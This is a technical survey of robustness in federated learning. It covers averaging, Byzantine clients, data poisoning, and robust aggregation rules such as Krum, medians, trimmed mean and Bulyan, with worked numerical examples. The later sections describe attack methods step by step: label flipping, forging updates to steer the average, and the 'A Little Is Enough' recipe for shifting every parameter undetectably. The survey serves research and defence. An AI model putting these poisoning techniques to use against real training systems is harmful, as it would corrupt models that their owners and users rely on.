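# Convergence and robustness in federated learning with Byzantine clients and poisoned data

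## Federated training, Byzantine clients and poisoned data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. The participants, or clients, compute changes to the model from their own data and send those changes, instead of the data, to a central server that coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph would improve language and image models, but much of it is too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. According to Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, Google has since adopted the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri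 and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

Federated training makes the server depend on client updates that it cannot check, because it never sees the data needed to recompute them. A client may send a wrong update because its hardware is faulty, because someone has corrupted its data, or because its owner wants to spoil the model. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed many replacements for the server's averaging step that limit how far a minority of bad clients can move the model. These defences also discard or distort information from honest clients, which can slow training and make the finished model less accurate, even when nobody attacks. Researchers have gradually worked out how large these effects are and how much of them can be avoided.

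### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written w. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts a given set of data. The gradient of the loss is a vector pointing in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly taking small steps in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales these steps.

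With n clients, one round of federated training in its simplest form runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters wₜ to the clients.
2. Each client i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data at wₜ.
3. Each client sends gᵢ back to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives and takes a step: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.

Training consists of T such rounds. Suppose the model is a single number w, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between w and the average of that client's data. Three clients have averages of 2, 4 and 9. At w = 0, they report gradients of −2, −4 and −9, whose mean is −5, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.5. Each further round moves w a tenth of the remaining distance to 5, the value that minimizes the average loss over the three clients.

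Real systems depart from this scheme in two ways. The server usually picks a random fraction of the clients in each round, and each chosen client takes several gradient steps before reporting the total change in its copy of the model. McMahan and colleagues called this algorithm federated averaging. They weighted each client by its number of examples, whereas much of the theory of robust training weights all clients equally. Clients take the extra local steps to reduce the number of rounds, because communication is the scarcest resource in federated systems. Phones upload at 1 MB/s or less, and each takes part in only a few rounds a day, when it is charging and on wi-fi. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than gradient descent with one synchronised step per round. A defence that adds rounds offsets some of this saving.

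### Gradient noise and heterogeneity

Honest clients' updates differ for two reasons, and almost every result about Byzantine clients depends on which one applies.

The first reason is sampling. A client usually estimates its gradient from a random batch instead of computing it on all its data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Take the client above whose average is 4, and let half its data points be 1 and half 7. If it draws one point at w = 0, it reports −1 or −7, though its true gradient is −4. The variance of this estimate is called the gradient noise, σ², and is 9 here. Larger batches reduce the variance, which falls to 1 with nine independent draws. A client can also reduce the noise by averaging its gradients over several rounds.

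The other reason is that the clients' data differ. One person's phone holds text messages about football and another's holds messages about nursing shifts. A language model needs different changes to suit each person, so the two phones compute different gradients even with all their data in every batch. In the three-client example, the gradients at the best value, w = 5, are 3, 1 and −4. They average to zero, but none of them is zero, so honest clients still compute gradients that point in different directions after training has succeeded.

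Heterogeneity is the size of this disagreement. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, bound it with two constants. Write ∇Lᵢ for the true gradient of honest client i and ∇L for the average over all honest clients. At every w the condition is:

average over honest clients of ‖∇Lᵢ(w) − ∇L(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(w)‖²

The constant G² covers disagreement between clients that persists at every value of the model's parameters. For the clients with averages 2, 4 and 9, G² is (9 + 1 + 16)/3, or about 8.7, and B² is zero. The B² term covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Allouah and colleagues use a two-client regression problem to show why a fixed bound alone is too narrow. Each client has a single data point, and their gradients are w and 0 for every w. The average gradient is w/2 and the mean squared deviation is w²/4, which exceeds any fixed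 G² once w is large enough. The condition holds with equality when B² = 1 and G² = 0.

Bigger batches do not reduce heterogeneity, because the clients' full datasets differ. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* points out that heterogeneity also makes malicious gradients harder to detect, because honest gradients naturally diverge.

### Forged updates and data poisoning

Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may fail in any way. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the difficulty of such failures to the fact that a Byzantine component can produce arbitrary data. In federated learning, a Byzantine client may send the server any message, through fault or malice. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine. Theorists usually grant them further powers so that a guarantee covers the worst case. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous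 Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), for example, assumes that they collude and may know the state of every other client. This literature assumes that the server is honest. It also assumes that f is below n/2, because the server could not tell which group was honest if the two were equal in size. The server aims to minimise the average loss of the honest clients only, since the "loss" of a client that invents its messages has no meaning.

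Clients can harm training in two ways. A Byzantine client can send a forged update, which it makes up instead of computing from data; many papers call this model poisoning. In data poisoning, the client follows the training procedure correctly, but someone has corrupted its examples or their labels. A simple method is label flipping. For example, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker can replace each label y with 9 − y, so pictures of a 2 are labeled 7.

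A client can do more damage by forging updates than by poisoning its data. In the three-client example, suppose the client with average 9 is the attacker, so the honest optimum is 3, and valid data lie between 0 and 10. The attacker can move the result of plain averaging to anywhere from 2 to about 5.3 by poisoning its data, and to any value by forging its update. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a similar example. The gradient of max(x, y) with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can produce another value, but a client that forges its update can report one.

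An attacker who forges updates has to break into the device and take over the training software, while one who poisons data only has to influence what the device stores. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore judge that an attacker could realistically forge updates from up to about 0.01% of clients and poison the data of up to about 0.1%.

Forging updates is a more general threat than poisoning data. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) points out that poisoned data reaches the server as a changed update, which a forger could have sent directly. Any guarantee against arbitrary forged updates therefore also covers data poisoning by the same number of clients, but the reverse need not hold. Usage of the term "Byzantine" varies, and the primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* also applies it to nodes with corrupt data.

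Untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse on inputs of every kind, are the ones that affect convergence and final accuracy. Backdoor attacks teach a model to misclassify inputs that carry a hidden trigger while behaving normally otherwise, and they are a separate problem with different defences. Untargeted damage can be hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a provider whose model reaches between 78% and 82% accuracy under attack and who, with no reliable benchmark for the task, never learns that 85% was possible.

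### Why averaging fails

Suppose ten clients each report a gradient for one parameter, and the server averages them. Nine honest clients report values between −1 and 1, but the tenth reports −1,000, which brings the mean to about −100. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves by about 10 in a single round, whereas the nine honest clients alone would have moved it by at most 0.1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one Byzantine client can make the average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other updates, where n is the number of clients. For example, if there are ten clients, the nine honest updates add up to 2 and the attacker wants a mean of 50, it sends 498, and the server computes (2 + 498)/10 = 50. The same argument works for every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so reweighting clients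 in advance does not help unless the server already knows which client is Byzantine and gives it a weight of zero.

This proof describes a worst case in which the attacker takes part in every round and knows what the other clients send. Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute that this case is relevant to large deployments. Experiments on robust training commonly assume that 20% to 50% of clients are bad, but 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. With the percentages of bad clients they consider realistic, plain averaging still produced working models, whose accuracies are given below.

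| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Forged updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues read these figures as proof that averaging is highly robust in practice. That conclusion is fair for data poisoning but generous for forged updates, which lowered the FEMNIST model's accuracy by ten percentage points when only one client in ten thousand was Byzantine. The server chose at most 50 clients per round, so at that share it would select a Byzantine client in only about one round in 200.

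### The trade-off and how to measure it

The server can limit an attacker's influence by discounting reports that lie far from the rest. The median of the ten numbers above, for example, stays between −1 and 1 whatever the tenth client sends. But the server cannot tell whether an outlier comes from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. Suppose eight clients report 0 and two honest clients with rare data report 10. The correct average is 2 but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the two. The more strictly a rule excludes outliers to keep out attackers, the more honest information it is liable to lose. Gradient noise alone can cause the same loss of information. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which honest reports follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about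 1.26. Adding more honest clients does not close this gap.

Four quantities measure a defence's overhead and effectiveness. One is the number of rounds needed to bring the error below a chosen target ε. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) studies this for convex losses, those with a single valley. With n clients and no attackers, ordinary averaging needs on the order of 1/(ε²n) rounds. When f of the clients are Byzantine, the paper's robust algorithm needs on the order of 1/(ε²n) + (f/n)²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better. With 100 clients of whom 10 are Byzantine, the two terms are equal, so robustness roughly doubles the rounds. With 1,000 clients and the same 10% share, the second term is ten times the first. This tenfold increase in clients would make averaging ten times faster in a fully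 honest federation, but it makes the robust algorithm less than twice as fast.

The error floor is the error that remains however long training runs, and it has to be measured separately because more rounds do not always help. Theorists express it as the loss above the honest clients' minimum. For neural networks, where finding that minimum is usually impractical, they use the squared length of the average honest gradient. For example, if the server follows the median of the gradients from the clients with averages 2, 4 and 9, training stops at w = 4, where the median is zero. The average loss there is 0.5 above its minimum at w = 5, even though all three clients are honest. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) gives an error bound that also has a floor, because part of the bound shrinks as T grows but another part,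 proportional to G², does not.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test examples that the finished model classifies correctly after Byzantine clients have taken part in its training. Experimenters report this figure most readily, but it depends on the attack they chose, so a defence that scores well may still fail against a better-designed attack. An upper bound on the error floor covers every attack that its assumptions allow, but it may be far more pessimistic than experimental results.

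No-attack accuracy is the accuracy with the defence switched on and every client honest. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, observe that Byzantine clients are not always present in practice, and that almost no earlier theory covered how robust rules perform without them. A defence can lower no-attack accuracy considerably. Karimireddy and colleagues, in their work on bucketing, trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, averaging reached 98.75% and a rule that takes the median of each parameter separately reached 80.36%. The median rule reached 97.72% when all clients drew from the same mixture. The loss also varies widely between defences. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR10 with 1,000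 clients, some robust rules matched the 86.6% of averaging, while the worst reached 35.1%.

Many robust rules require the server's operator to choose f̂, the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate, without knowing the true number f. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge if f̂ is below f. If f̂ is above f, training remains stable, but the worst-case error grows with f̂, even when f is zero.

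## First robust aggregation rules and their cost, 2017–2018

In 2017 and 2018, three groups of researchers published the aggregation rules that most later work extends or attacks. Each rule changes only the server's averaging step. The rules discard different amounts of what the clients send, and this largely determines how much accuracy they lose.

A small example is enough to run them all. Six clients each report a gradient with two components, and the server's operator has set f̂ = 1. Five of the clients are honest and report

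A = (1, 2), B = (2, 1), C = (3, 4), D = (4, 2), E = (5, 6).

The five honest clients drew their data from the same distribution, so their reports differ only because of gradient noise. The mean of their reports is (3, 3). The sixth client is Byzantine and reports (−45, −45), which moves the plain average of all six to (−5, −5), opposite to the direction of the honest mean.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

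Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proposed Krum, a rule that selects the client update with the closest neighbours and uses it unchanged. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the server's procedure in the following form:

1. For each update, it computes the squared distance to every other update.
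2. It adds up the n − f̂ − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It takes the update with the lowest score as the gradient for the round.

The rule requires n ≥ 2f̂ + 3. With six clients and f̂ = 1, each score is the sum of three squared distances. The squared distances from B to A, D and C are 2, 5 and 10, so B scores 17. A and D score 19 each, C scores 21, E scores 57 and the forged update scores 13,260. Krum therefore returns B, (2, 1), and discards the other five updates, four of which are honest.

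Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its near neighbours only, which blocks an attack by two colluding clients. If it summed the squared distances to all the other updates, it would select the update nearest the plain average. One client could then send a huge vector to drag the average away, and the other could get its own vector selected by placing it close to the average's new position.

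Blanchard and colleagues also described an extension, Multi-Krum, which computes the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. Krum is the case m = 1. With m = 3, the server averages A, B and D and gets about (2.33, 1.67). With m = n − f̂ = 5, it averages all five honest updates and recovers (3, 3) exactly.

### Geometric median of means

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) starts from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of vectors. Minimizing the total squared distance would give the average instead. Because the distances aren't squared, a vector a thousand units away pulls on the result no harder than one a single unit away.

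Their server divides the clients' gradients into k groups, averages within each group and takes the geometric median of the k averages. Suppose k = 3 and the groups are A with B, C with D, and E with the forged update. The group averages are (1.5, 1.5), (3.5, 3) and (−20, −19.5). When a triangle has an angle of 120° or more, the geometric median of its corners is the corner at that angle. These three points form a very flat triangle with such an angle at (1.5, 1.5), so that point is their geometric median.

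The forged update spoils its whole group, so E's honest report is lost too. Since f Byzantine clients can spoil f groups, the server needs more than 2f groups to keep a clean majority. More groups mean fewer clients in each, so less averaging happens before the median. The rule is plain averaging when k = 1 and becomes the geometric median of the individual updates when k = n. Chen, Su and Xu assume that the server knows how many Byzantine clients to expect and can choose k accordingly.

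### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each component of the gradient as a separate list of numbers. One, the coordinate-wise median, takes the middle value of each list, or the mean of the middle two when n is even. In the example, the first components are −45, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so their median is 2.5. The second components are −45, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, so their median is 2.

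The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the values from each end of every list and averages the rest. With β = 1/6, it removes one value from each end. The first component becomes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 and the second (1 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.25. Along with the forged values, the server discards E's 5 and 6 at the opposite end. Trimming always removes some honest values because it takes as many from the top as from the bottom.

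The table adds a case with no attacker. The sixth client is now honest and reports (9, 9), an unlucky draw from the same distribution, which moves the honest mean to (4, 4). The operator does not know that this client is honest and leaves f̂ at 1. The errors are squared distances from the honest mean.

| Rule | Result with (−45, −45) forged | Error | Result with (9, 9) honest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
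| Averaging | (−5, −5) | 128 | (4, 4) | 0 |
| Krum | (2, 1) | 5 | (2, 1) | 13 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | (2.33, 1.67) | 2.2 | (2.33, 1.67) | 8.2 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | (3, 3) | 0 | (3, 3) | 2 |
| Geometric median of 3 group means | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | (3.5, 3) | 1.25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.5, 2) | 1.25 | (3.5, 3) | 1.25 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (2.5, 2.25) | 0.8 | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.5 |

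Six updates are far too few to rank the rules, and the forged update is crude; attackers soon learned to place theirs within the spread of the honest ones. But every robust rule has some error in the last column, because each discards or gives less weight to an honest client whose update happened to be far from the others. Krum has the largest error there, larger than its error under attack.

### Krum and gradient noise

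Averaging combines information from the clients and also reduces noise. If n honest clients send independent estimates of the same gradient, each with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. With 20 clients and σ² = 9, the average has variance 0.45. Krum returns a single client's estimate, so the variance of its output stays near 9 however many clients take part.

Krum selects a central update, which may be unusually close to the mean when updates have only two components. In a model with a million parameters, this helps very little. When independent noise affects every parameter, nearly all the updates are about the same distance from the true gradient, so none is much better than the others.

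The noise also limits what theory can promise. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum moves the model in a useful direction only when the gradient is long compared with the noise. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* states their condition as

2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)) · σ² < ‖∇L‖²

where ∇L is the true gradient and the operator has set f̂ = f. For 20 clients of whom 6 are Byzantine, the factor in front of σ² is 208, so the variance has to be less than 1/208 of the squared length of the gradient. Even with f = 0 the factor is 40. The gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, so with a fixed batch size the condition eventually fails and the proof stops short of the minimum.

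Larger batches can reduce this noise, because the variance of a client's gradient is inversely proportional to its batch size. For Krum to match the noise level of averaging over 20 clients, each client would need a batch about 20 times as large. That requires about 20 times the computation per round or, if total computation is fixed, leaves about a twentieth as many rounds.

Multi-Krum slows training less than Krum because it uses more of the updates. The *Supplementary proofs* to AggregaThor, a robust training system built on TensorFlow in 2019, give its speed relative to averaging as √(m/n) when no client is Byzantine, where m is the number of updates kept and n is the number of clients. With 100 clients and m = 90, that is 0.95, against 0.1 for Krum. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) derived a ratio of m/n for Multi-Bulyan, a more elaborate successor, which would be 0.9 in the same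 setting. The server can keep 90 updates only if f̂ is at most 10, so an operator who allows for more attackers loses more speed, even if none are present.

### Blanchard and colleagues' experiments

Blanchard and colleagues measured the loss on two small datasets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and spambase (4,601 emails labeled spam or legitimate). In their main comparison, each honest client computed its gradient on a batch of only three examples, which made the updates very noisy. They tested both averaging and Krum with no Byzantine clients and with a third of the clients Byzantine.

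Krum withstood the attack, but a conference reviewer of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) wrote that without an attack it "lags far behind simple averaging". Another reviewer asked whether the difference in error was bounded and how much performance a user had to give up for robustness. The paper's plots showed the gap, but its theory gave no upper bound on it.

A further experiment, on what the paper called the cost of resilience, varied the batch size up to about 100 and recorded the error after 500 rounds. Larger batches brought Krum closer to averaging, as the variance argument predicts. One reviewer objected that 500 rounds cover only an early phase of training. Krum uses one client's batch per round, so at 100 examples per batch it uses 50,000 examples in 500 rounds, less than one pass through MNIST. Averaging uses every client's batch, and therefore many times more data. The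 experiment thus measures how far Krum falls behind early in training, but not whether it would catch up given enough rounds or settle at a higher error.

The last experiment set m = n − f for Multi-Krum. The reviewer who had questioned the 500 rounds pointed out that this choice requires knowing f, and asked for results at other values of m, which would have shown the trade-off between speed and safety. In *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) cite the original figures and several later comparisons as evidence that Multi-Krum is both faster and more robust than Krum.

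The harshest reviewer argued that Krum only became worthwhile when a third of the clients were Byzantine, an extremely high rate, and that averaging would remain very competitive at realistic rates. In the reviewer's view, no sensible practitioner would accept so large a loss of accuracy to guard against so unlikely an event. The objection is fair for Krum with tiny batches, and stronger given the much lower shares of bad clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues later judged realistic. It applies less to Multi-Krum, which loses much less accuracy when there are no attackers.

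### Yin and colleagues' error rates

Krum's analysis concerns noise that clients draw afresh in every round. Yin and colleagues instead studied the error that arises because a finite sample never represents the underlying distribution perfectly. In their setting, each client holds a fixed set of s examples and computes its gradient on all of them, so there is no batch noise. They measured the error as the distance between the learned parameters and w*, the parameters that minimise the expected loss over the distribution.

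For strongly convex losses, which have a single valley that curves upwards at least at some minimum rate, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

(1/√s) · (f/n + 1/√n)

where n is the number of clients, f the number of Byzantine ones and s the number of examples per client. The expression leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of parameters d.

The term 1/√(sn) is the ordinary statistical error of a federation without attackers. One client's estimate from s examples is typically off by about 1/√s, and averaging n such estimates reduces the error by a factor of √n. The term (f/n)/√s is the error that Byzantine clients can add. Honest reports already scatter by about 1/√s, so f Byzantine clients can all shift theirs by that much in the same direction without standing out, which moves the average by about (f/n)/√s.

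Gradient descent with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean reaches this limit. With the coordinate-wise median, the error has one more term:

(1/√s) · (f/n + 1/√n) + 1/s

The extra 1/s term comes from the gap between the median and the mean of skewed client reports. This gap is roughly proportional to the skewness of the reports times their spread. Averaging each gradient over s examples divides both by √s, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/s, but adding clients does not reduce it.

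With 100 clients, 10,000 examples per client and all the omitted constants set to 1, the optimal error without Byzantine clients is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. One Byzantine client raises it to 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.1) = 0.0011, and ten double it to 0.002. The median adds 0.0001 in each case. Since the optimal error is proportional to 1/√s, the honest clients would need four times as much data to make up for the ten Byzantine clients.

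The median does much worse when many clients hold little data each, as phones often do. With 10,000 honest clients and 100 examples per client, the total is still a million examples, and the trimmed mean's error is again about 0.001. The median's extra term is now 0.01, ten times the rest of its error. Yin and colleagues therefore claim that the median is optimal only when s is at least of the order of n.

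Chen, Su and Xu had obtained a weaker rate for the geometric median of means. Its error with f ≥ 1 Byzantine clients is at most about √f times the best possible error for a centralised system without failures. With ten Byzantine clients, that factor is about 3.2, compared with 2 for the trimmed mean in the example above. They suspected that better algorithms or a finer analysis might remove the √f, and Yin and colleagues' rate for the trimmed mean improves on theirs.

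Robust aggregation barely increases the number of rounds. Ordinary gradient descent on a strongly convex loss cuts the remaining error by a constant factor in each round, and Chen, Su and Xu proved that their robust version still needs only on the order of log(sn) rounds. Yin and colleagues gave a one-round algorithm that is optimal for quadratic losses, again provided that s is at least on the order of n.

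### Why robustness looked nearly free

By the end of 2018, these results suggested that Krum's poor performance without attackers was specific to Krum. With f = 0 and almost no trimming, the trimmed mean's error is of the same order as that of averaging. Attackers add error proportional to their share of the clients, and the lower bound proves that no method can avoid this. Alistarh and colleagues had found a similar result for the number of rounds, where the added term is proportional to (f/n)² and is also zero without attackers.

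The optimal rates hold for strongly convex losses, but neural network losses are generally not convex. Yin and colleagues acknowledged that some of their rates may depend too heavily on the number of parameters, and modern models have millions or more. The trimmed mean attains its rate only if β is close to the true share f/n. If an operator trims 20% from each end as a precaution, the guarantee contains 0.2 in place of f/n, even if every client is honest.

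The most important condition is that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Chen, Su and Xu state it explicitly, as do Yin and colleagues, and Krum's guarantee also requires honest updates to be noisy estimates of one common gradient. Under this assumption, an honest outlier differs from the other honest updates only by chance. The server can discard it and lose only some averaging, because the remaining honest clients estimate the same quantity. Honest updates also move closer together as each client collects more data, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass off a harmful update as honest.

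Both arguments fail if clients hold different kinds of data. An honest outlier may hold rare data that the other clients cannot replace, and collecting more examples per client does not change the heterogeneity G². Federated learning is meant for clients whose data differ, and in experiments from 2020 onwards the early rules failed on such data.

### Worst-case bounds for Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum has remained in wide use, and Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum. They bounded its robustness coefficient κ, which measures the worst error an aggregation rule can make relative to how much the honest updates disagree. For a rule F that combines updates x₁, …, xₙ, they define it as the largest possible value of

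‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / (average over i in S of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²)

where S is the set of n − f honest updates and x̄_S is their mean. The maximum runs over all possible updates and all choices of S, since the server cannot know which clients are honest. In the six-client example under attack, the honest updates have a variance of 5.2 and Krum's squared error is 5, so the ratio is 0.96 for that particular set. A small κ matters for training because an earlier convergence theorem bounds the damage to the final model by an amount proportional to it.

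They present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is the first for robustness measured by κ, but the *Supplementary proofs* to AggregaThor had claimed a weaker form of resilience for Multi-Krum in 2019. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) also gives a guarantee for a slightly modified version of the rule, using a different measure of robustness. The new result adds upper and lower bounds on κ, a single number that allows comparisons between rules.

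For Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had proved that κ is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles and colleagues lower the constant from 6 to (1 + √2)², or about 5.83. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, their upper bound is

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²

With 100 clients of whom 10 are Byzantine, and f̂ = f, the formulas give the following values.

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
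|---|---|---|
| Any robust rule | 0.125 | no general limit |
| Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* | 0.125 | 6.75 |
| Krum, Bareilles and colleagues | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum with m = 90, Bareilles and colleagues | 0.50 | 2.62 |

The lower bound for Krum comes from an example with one-dimensional updates, in which 49 clients report 1 and 51, including all ten Byzantine clients, report 0. The honest mean is 49/90, or 0.54, but Krum can only return 0 or 1. It returns 0 because updates in the larger cluster have closer neighbours. Its squared error is 0.296, which is 1.20 times the honest variance of 0.248.

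Multi-Krum's lower bound uses a different arrangement. Ten honest clients report −1 and eighty report 0, while the ten Byzantine clients report a value just below 1. The forged values are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s are, so Multi-Krum keeps all ten forged values and drops the −1s. The honest mean is −0.11, but the server computes 0.11.

Multi-Krum's upper bound supports the practice of averaging many updates. With these numbers of clients, it equals Krum's until m reaches 39 and then falls steadily up to m = 90. This does not prove that Multi-Krum is safer, because the two ranges in the table overlap. Krum's true coefficient could be 1.3 and Multi-Krum's 2.5. Bareilles and colleagues showed only that Multi-Krum's bounds are never worse than Krum's. They did not determine the exact coefficients of the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean.

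The bounds also differ in how well they measure error when every client is honest. With f = f̂ = 0 and 100 clients, Krum's lower bound is still 98/102, or 0.96, so in the worst case its squared error can be almost as large as the full variance of the honest updates. This error reflects the noise reduction that Krum loses by not averaging. In the same setting, Multi-Krum with m = n is identical to averaging and makes no error, but its upper bound is 1, which is too loose to measure the rule's error without an attack.

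## Attacks hidden in the spread of honest updates, 2018–2020

Early tests of robust rules used attackers who sent outliers or flipped labels. Between 2018 and 2020, four research groups showed that attackers can do more damage with less conspicuous updates. A robust rule has to accept updates that differ from one another as much as honest ones do, so an attacker who stays within that range can push the model slightly in a harmful direction every round.

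In the six-client example, the five honest clients sent (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 6), with a mean of (3, 3), and the Byzantine client sent (−45, −45). If it sends (1, 1) instead, neither value looks unusual, because one honest client also sent a 1 in the first component and another sent a 1 in the second.

| Rule | Error with (−45, −45) | Result with (1, 1) | Error with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
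| Averaging | 128 | (2.67, 2.67) | 0.22 |
| Krum | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 0 | (2.2, 2) | 1.64 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.25 | (2.5, 2) | 1.25 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.8 | (2.5, 2.25) | 0.8 |

Multi-Krum rejected the outlier but now keeps the forged update and discards the honest update at (5, 6), which lies farthest from the others. The median and the trimmed mean give the same results as before, because the earlier, more extreme value affected them no more than this one does. Averaging now has the smallest error of the five rules.

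An error of this size would matter little in a single round. Gradient noise changes direction from round to round and largely cancels, but an attacker can shift the average in the same direction every time. For the three clients with averages 2, 4 and 9, the mean gradient is w − 5. If an attack subtracts 1 from it in every round, training stops at w = 6, where the honest gradient of 1 offsets the attack. The attack has created an error floor, because more rounds don't bring the model closer to 5.

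### Model size and the Bulyan rule

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault showed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that an attacker's leeway grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of parameters. Krum scores an update by its distance from others, and in a large model that distance is a poor measure of how much any one parameter differs.

Suppose a model has d parameters, and honest reports of each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2d. An attacker sends the honest mean for every parameter except one, which it changes by x. The squared distance from this forged update to an honest one is about d + x², so the forgery is no farther away than another honest update if x is at most √d. With a million parameters, the attacker can move one of them by 1,000 standard deviations.

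An attacker can make training with Krum converge to a poor model. Krum's convergence proof shows only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the loss of a neural network has many such points, some of which are poor models. El Mhamdi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on MNIST and CIFAR10.

Their remedy, Bulyan, combines Krum with a form of trimmed mean:

1. The server runs Krum, moves the selected update to a separate set, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set holds n − 2f̂ of them.
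2. For each parameter, it averages the n − 4f̂ values in the set that lie closest to their median.

The second step prevents a large change to a single parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan limits how far an attacker can shift each parameter to the order of σ/√d, where σ measures the noise of a whole update. In the example above, σ is √d, so the limit is on the order of 1 instead of 1,000.

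Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f̂ + 3, so it tolerates just under a quarter of the clients being Byzantine, compared with just under half for Krum. It also discards a lot of honest information. With 39 clients and f̂ = 9, the largest value the rule allows, the first step keeps 21 updates and the second averages only three values per parameter. In this setting, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that Bulyan slowed training even with no attacker. They considered it reasonable to make up for this with larger batches.

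### A Little Is Enough

Bulyan limits the change to each parameter, but an attacker can change all of them at once. Moving a million parameters by one standard deviation each shifts the model as far, in total distance, as moving one parameter by 1,000. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this idea:

1. The attacker lets the clients it controls compute honest updates, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across them.
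2. It chooses a number of standard deviations, z.
3. Every client it controls sends the mean plus z standard deviations in every parameter.

The attacker does not need to see anyone else's data, because its own clients are representative of the rest when all clients draw from the same distribution.

Baruch and colleagues chose z as the furthest the forged values could move while still determining the median. If 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine, the attacker needs two more for a majority, so it looks for a value that about two honest clients will exceed by chance. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z = 1.75. This slightly overstates z, because only 26 of the clients are honest, and two out of 26 gives z = 1.43. In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues counted only honest clients in the formula, and with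 5 Byzantine clients out of 25 they got a z of only about 0.25.

Baruch and colleagues first measured how sensitive training is to such shifts by applying them to every client with no defence in place. A shift of half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR10 and from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST. At 1.5 standard deviations, accuracy fell to 17.5% on CIFAR10 and 77.8% on MNIST.

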